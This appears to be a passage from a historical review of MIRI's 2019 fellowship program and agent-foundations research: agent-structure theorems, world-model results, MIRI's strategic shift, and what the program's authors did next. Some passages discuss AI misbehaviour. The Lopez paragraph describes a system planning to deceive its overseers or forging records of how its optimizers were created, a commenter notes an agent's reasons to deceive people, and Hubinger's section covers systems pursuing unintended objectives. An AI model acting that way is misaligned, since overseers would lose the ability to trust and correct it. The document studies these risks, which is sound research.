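Adele Lopez's "Optimization Provenance", which sets out a research agenda developed with Hubinger, applies the idea of causal history to transparency. Lopez divided an optimizer into a world model, an objective and an optimization process, much like Garrabrant's three ingredients. The agenda aimed to let people understand every optimizer inside an AI system and the process that created it. If a system planned to deceive its overseers, some optimizer would have to come up with the plan, and the overseers could see this before the system acted. The agenda also called for control over when a system creates new optimizers, and for checks on the records of how optimizers were created, since a system might forge them. Lopez expected that making world models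 understandable would be the hardest part. One commenter had trouble picturing such a record and asked for toy examples, but got no reply on the post.

Hjalmar Wijk's "Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment" describes the alignment problem without using the concept of agency. Developers search through many possible models until one passes their tests, which cover only a small fraction of the situations the model will meet. In a new situation, the model may fail harmlessly by doing something stupid, or dangerously by competently doing something nobody wanted. Wijk then reintroduces agency through the hypothesis that, if the search favors simple models and the tests are general enough, many of the models that pass will be maximizing some utility function internally. This is close to a probabilistic version of Garrabrant's claim. Wijk thought it would be good news if true, because one could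 predict how such a model would behave in new situations by understanding its goal. A commenter found this surprising, since an agent may have reasons to deceive people that a non-agent lacks. Wijk also doubted the hypothesis, partly because real systems have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about.

### Wentworth's version and a $5,000 bounty

John Wentworth made the related claim that a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very likely contains a world model and a search process. He explained what would count as a solution in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof of the claim, with the prize shrinking to zero over about a year. (Dovetail's history of the question, *Agent structure problem*, attributes the bounty to Wentworth.)

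Wentworth's main requirement was that the system actually contain the parts. For example, a search process must be a largely separate subsystem that takes in a problem, returns a plan, and otherwise exchanges almost no information with the rest of the system. A theorem showing only that a system behaves as if it had such parts would get "no credit". The environment also had to be able to contain facts hidden from the agent, as the real world does. Wentworth set a higher standard for disproofs, which would have to work for every plausible way of making the claim precise. He expected people to submit arguments from Rice's theorem and said these would not persuade him, because real agents and environments are not arbitrary programs.

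Alex Flint answered with an algorithm that mixes modeling and planning. At each step, it samples several possible models of the world and adjusts its plan to do better in each of them, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence. Flint argued that the algorithm should eventually reach the same plan as a system that models the world first and then plans, but its memory would never hold a model of what it believes overall. But the algorithm would generally need more computation than such a system, and Flint thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate the two tasks. If so, a theorem of this kind could rest largely on limits on computing power.

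### Dovetail's attempt to state the problem

A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program, worked on the problem in early 2024. Its account, *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, became Dovetail's version of the problem. The team provisionally described an agent as having a model of the world, a component that plans, and some record of which outcomes the agent prefers. In the team's setup, a system and an environment take turns, with the system receiving an observation and returning an action. The setup leaves out embedded agency because the system is outside its environment.

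The team proposed running each system in many environments and keeping the systems that perform well. The environments have to be varied, because if they were all mazes without loops, a system that nobody would call an agent could always succeed by following the left wall.

The team excluded lookup tables by limiting the length of a system's description, instead of looking for an agent in a table's history. With ten possible observations at each step, a table for 20 steps needs 10²⁰ rows, one for each sequence. A system with a much shorter description must have compressed the table somehow, and the team hoped that good compression would require agent-like structure. They wanted a theorem that would give the minimum amount of agent structure a system could have, based on the length of its description, how long it had run and how well it had performed.

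The team said the claim was not yet even a conjecture, because most of its terms were undefined. Dovetail argues that either answer would be useful. If the claim is mostly true, behavior puts a limit on how agentic a system can be. If it is false, people may be able to build highly capable systems that are less dangerous because they are not agents.

### Must capable agents contain world models?

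Researchers have made more progress on world models than on goals or search. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that anyone who can observe a sufficiently capable agent's choices can work out how its environment behaves.

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and the agent has to pull it ten times. It may aim either for the door to open at most *r* times or for it to open more than *r* times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The chances are as follows:

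| *r* | Opens at most *r* times | Opens more than *r* times | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

An ideal agent switches bets when *r* reaches 7, so an observer who knows nothing about the lever can infer that it works about seven times in ten. More pulls give a more precise estimate.

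The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, whose rules never change. The agent does not act randomly. For every goal with up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *p* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the error in the estimate is at most

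√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.11 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception, because Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error.

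The theorem improves on the good regulator theorem, an older result that Garrabrant had named as a template for his claim. People often take the older theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that a certain kind of controller does not act randomly, and by the theorem's standard even a controller that always takes the same action would count as a model.

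But the new theorem does not establish what architecture produces an agent's behavior. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so it also applies to a giant lookup table that lists the right action for every goal. The table contains a world model in the sense that someone could extract one from it, but it never uses the model to plan, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that their agents plan with theirs. The observer also supplies the goals, so the theorem cannot show that the agent has any of its own. The theorem would fail Wentworth's test because it focuses on behavior and because it assumes a fully visible environment.

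*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes the theorem's assumptions in two ways. It extends the theorem to agents that act randomly, provided that δ is below 1/2. Without this limit, an agent could choose every bet by flipping a coin, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that for agents that do not act randomly, much simpler goals are enough, each offering only two sequences of steps.

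The extension to hidden states is a smaller advance than it seems. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, and an agent can reach a goal without knowing it. In the proof, the best strategy is to choose the right bet and then move at random until the required events happen. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

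*What Capable Agents Must Know* requires good performance only on average over a range of tasks, and it allows random actions and hidden states. It concludes that capable agents need world models and a memory that works like beliefs about what they cannot see. When the tasks divide into separate blocks, the information inside the agent must divide in a similar way. This is closer to the separate parts Wentworth wanted, but it shows only how information is organized, not that the agent has a distinct component for searching or planning.

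None of these theorems shows that an agent has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues recently defined a system as goal-directed to the extent that its behavior can be predicted by assuming it is optimizing for something, which is very close to Kovarik's approach. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that has none, every path is equally good, so its search looks the same as aimless wandering. If it finds and eats a piece of cheese, its behavior may not show whether it wanted that piece, any cheese or just food.

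They argue that looking inside the system does not settle this either, because researchers must still decide which internal states count as having which goal. They conclude that goal-directedness is a measure of how well a formal model fits a system, which is roughly what Kovarik proposed in 2019. If they are right, the goal in Garrabrant's definition of an agent-like architecture may depend on the observer as much as the behavior does.

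## What became of the program and its people?

MIRI expected to run the program again and wrote in a December fundraising post that it was considering a shorter MSFP for 2020 (MIRI, 2019). It also planned ten AIRCS workshops for programmers, up from eight in 2019, and expected to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. CFAR planned to keep roughly the same mix of workshops as in the previous two years.

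The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted these plans. MIRI moved most of its operations to more rural areas in March 2020, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, and as of 2023 MIRI had no active plans for more, according to its *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* page.

CFAR's main activity was in-person workshops. In June 2020, CFAR instructor Adam Scholl wrote in reply to the forum question *How is it going with CFAR* that the organization was on sabbatical. Its staff were reading and learning while they considered online workshops, mentoring by video call or helping other organizations.

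The pandemic was only part of the reason for the break. Scholl wrote that CFAR had already meant to set aside a couple of months that year. In December, CFAR had described a possible schedule alternating three-month sprints with one-month sabbaticals, because its staff regularly burned out. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left by then, five gave burnout as a substantial reason. CFAR was also losing a major funder. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, compiled by Issa Rice and Vipul Naik, Open Philanthropy made an "exit grant" of $375,000 in February 2020, enough for about a year of operating support.

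The 2019 edition of MSFP is the last known one. Searches for editions in 2020, 2021 and 2022 found none, and MIRI did not mention the program in its long review of 2020. The *Predicted AI alignment event calendar* lists an MSFP in Bodega Bay in August 2020, but its compiler marked the entry as a guess based on earlier years. Neither organization appears to have announced that the program was over.

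MIRI later ran a small workshop, around the start of 2022, on what makes some concepts better than others, which it connected to how revolutionary science works. The topic is close to the "deconfusion" that MSFP tried to teach, but MIRI did not present the workshop as a successor to MSFP. CFAR held four workshops in Czechia in autumn 2022. In *2022 Czech Workshops*, Kingsley (2025) calls them CFAR's first "mainline" (general reasoning) workshops since the lockdowns.

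### MIRI gives up agent foundations

MIRI continued to work on agent foundations for several years after the program. In MIRI's 2020 review, Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that a separate, mostly unpublished line of research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That research aimed to find a practical basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that developers use to train neural networks.

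MIRI chose two more theoretical works as its most interesting public research of 2020. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent has a fixed boundary, with observations coming in and actions going out. In Garrabrant's framework, the boundary depends on how one divides up a physical situation. For example, one can treat a car as part of the driver's environment, or treat the driver and car together as the agent.

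The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. A standard Bayesian reasoner spreads its belief over a set of hypotheses and shifts it toward those that predict well, which works best if one of them is true. Infra-Bayesianism is for cases where the true environment may not be in the set, as is usually the case for an embedded agent.

MIRI's priorities changed more sharply in the next few years. MIRI (2024) says its focus on agent foundations began in 2013. By April 2024, its top priority was public communication and policy (MIRI, *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to a long halt in frontier AI development. It still supported some technical research.

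Two months later, MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they came to doubt that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group with restricted funding under MIRI's legal sponsorship. It already had such an arrangement with the research group AI Impacts. MIRI praised the team's work and gave no sign that it thought the theory was mistaken.

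A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the newsletter thought it was odd for an organization that wanted a pause in AI development to drop research that needed time, since the point of a pause is to gain time for research. Someone at MIRI (2024) replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, but that they personally thought it was better for the work to exist than not. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, and the same person expected it to sponsor more.

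This reply only partly answers the objection. If no pause happens, slow theoretical work may arrive too late. But if MIRI gets the long pause it wants, lack of time is no longer a reason to prefer other research. MIRI would then need another reason to think agent foundations less promising, and the reply did not include one.

Other commenters thought separation could help the researchers by letting them set their own agenda and raise money from people who disagreed with MIRI's politics. But a new network called AFFINE applied for funding on behalf of several former MIRI researchers and received relatively little. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote in August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The decision process, followed by grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time that year.

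In a December fundraising post, MIRI (2025) described its two main teams as communications and governance, and said that it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research in-house. Commenting on a copy of the post, a MIRI employee gave the personal opinion that the Agent Foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, but said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had led to essentially nothing. The employee did not say which ideas had become basic, and was defending MIRI to potential donors.

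MIRI also began recruiting through a fellowship again. In *Announcing* (2025), yams, peterbarnett and colleagues invited applications for an eight-week program in 2026, partly to find full-time staff. The subject was technical governance, which at MIRI includes how to monitor the computing power used for AI.

### Did the program produce researchers?

The most prominent figures on impact come from CFAR. In December 2019 it counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended "a workshop of some sort". CFAR believed that workshops had played a real causal part in at least 15 of the 66 careers.

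These figures are almost no help in judging MSFP 2019. They pool it with earlier editions, AIRCS, CFAR's general workshops and other events, and CFAR did not report how many of the 38 people had attended MSFP. CFAR was also writing less than four months after the program ended, when few of the 2019 fellows would have had time to finish a degree or change jobs. It noted that similar programs had often taken a couple of years to have an effect.

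Even for the workshops as a whole, attendance is a poor guide to influence. Some people may already have been working in the field when they attended. For example, CFAR ran a workshop for MIRI researchers in November 2017 and later held one at FHI. Others may have attended because they had already decided on a career in alignment. CFAR's smaller figure of 15 is meant to allow for this, but it depends on judgments about what people would have done otherwise. CFAR admitted that neither it nor the participants were good at judging this, and that it had "limited ability to track the effects of our workshops". It hoped to hire someone to help collect and analyze more data.

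CFAR also started its count with people who had become researchers. This leaves out everyone who attended a workshop and then did something else, so it does not give a success rate. CFAR was raising money at the time, and much of its case for funding rested on these careers.

MIRI interviewed finalists for the 2019 program, so it could have estimated the program's effect by tracking both the fellows and the finalists it narrowly rejected. Suppose that after three years, 12 of the 31 fellows and 10 of 31 similar rejected finalists were working on alignment. The program would then seem to account for about two of the fellows' careers, rather than all 12. Neither organization appears to have published such a comparison.

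MIRI wrote in 2019 that its hires and job trials typically came from the shorter AIRCS workshops, though it added that MSFP played "a similar role". The 2015 program may have done better. Open Philanthropy understood that it had been "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI", according to a passage quoted in the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Open Philanthropy cited this as a possible exception to CFAR's otherwise limited improvement over two years. This judgment carries some weight because it came from a funder with doubts about CFAR, but it cannot be applied to the 2019 program, which had different participants.

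Career counts would also leave out some of what the organizers hoped to achieve. CFAR guessed that about half of its total impact came from other effects, such as better reasoning about catastrophic risks and useful friendships. It thought MSFP and AIRCS offered a kind of technical education that was still fairly rare. This is plausible, but CFAR acknowledged that outsiders would find its evidence on these points harder to assess.

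### What the authors did next

Several writing-day authors later did substantial work in the field, but some were already established. Garrabrant and Demski were MIRI researchers when they wrote their posts, so their later work is weak evidence of the program's effect on newcomers. In MIRI's 2020 review, Demski highlighted essays that continued his move away from classical decision theory, including "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions". He also highlighted a revised "Dutch book" against causal decision theory, which is an argument that an agent following the theory will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

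Evan Hubinger, the author of the post on corrigibility, had joined MIRI by December 2019. MIRI introduced him as a co-author of "Risks from Learned Optimization" and a former OpenAI intern, so he too had done alignment research before he was hired. Hubinger thought his biggest project of 2020 was probably a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. He judged each proposal on four questions:

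- **Outer alignment:** is the system's training objective what people actually want?
- **Inner alignment:** does the trained system really pursue that objective?
- **Training competitiveness:** is it practical to train the system this way, compared with less safe methods?
- **Performance competitiveness:** is the finished system as useful as its rivals?

A proposal can do well on one question and fail another. For example, developers might choose a good objective but end up with a system that learned to pursue a different one that earned the same rewards in training.

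Hubinger also began mentoring newcomers that year. By 2022 he and John Wentworth, both writing-day authors, were mentors in the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS), which the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran in Berkeley over the summer. MATS paired aspiring researchers with established ones (SERI, 2022), so it did part of the job that MSFP had done. Wentworth was also still working on agent-like structure in 2022.

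Daniel Kokotajlo was at AI Impacts by July 2020, when MIRI's *July 2020 Newsletter* (2020) linked to his discussion of how the world might change before anyone builds artificial general intelligence. He had already written about the pace of AI progress in a writing-day post, "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage". That post has a score of 122 and the one on commitment races has 165, the two highest scores in Pace's collection.

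A soft takeoff is a gradual rise in AI capabilities rather than a sudden jump. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. Such an advantage may seem to require a sudden jump, because gradual progress gives rivals time to keep up.

One argument for the claim in Kokotajlo's title is that the same lead in time matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a project is one year ahead of its nearest rival. If AI then makes research ten times faster and the project stays a year ahead, its lead equals ten years of progress at the old rate. An army with slightly newer equipment than its enemy may still lose, but ten years of extra progress could be decisive.

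The weak point is the assumption that the project stays a year ahead. If its rival's research also becomes ten times faster, the rival can do a year of the old work in about five weeks. The lead then shrinks to five weeks, which is again worth only one year of progress at the old rate. So the argument needs a reason for the rival to remain slow. Building a data center might take a year however good the research tools are, or the leader might keep its best tools secret, though it would then give up the income from selling them.
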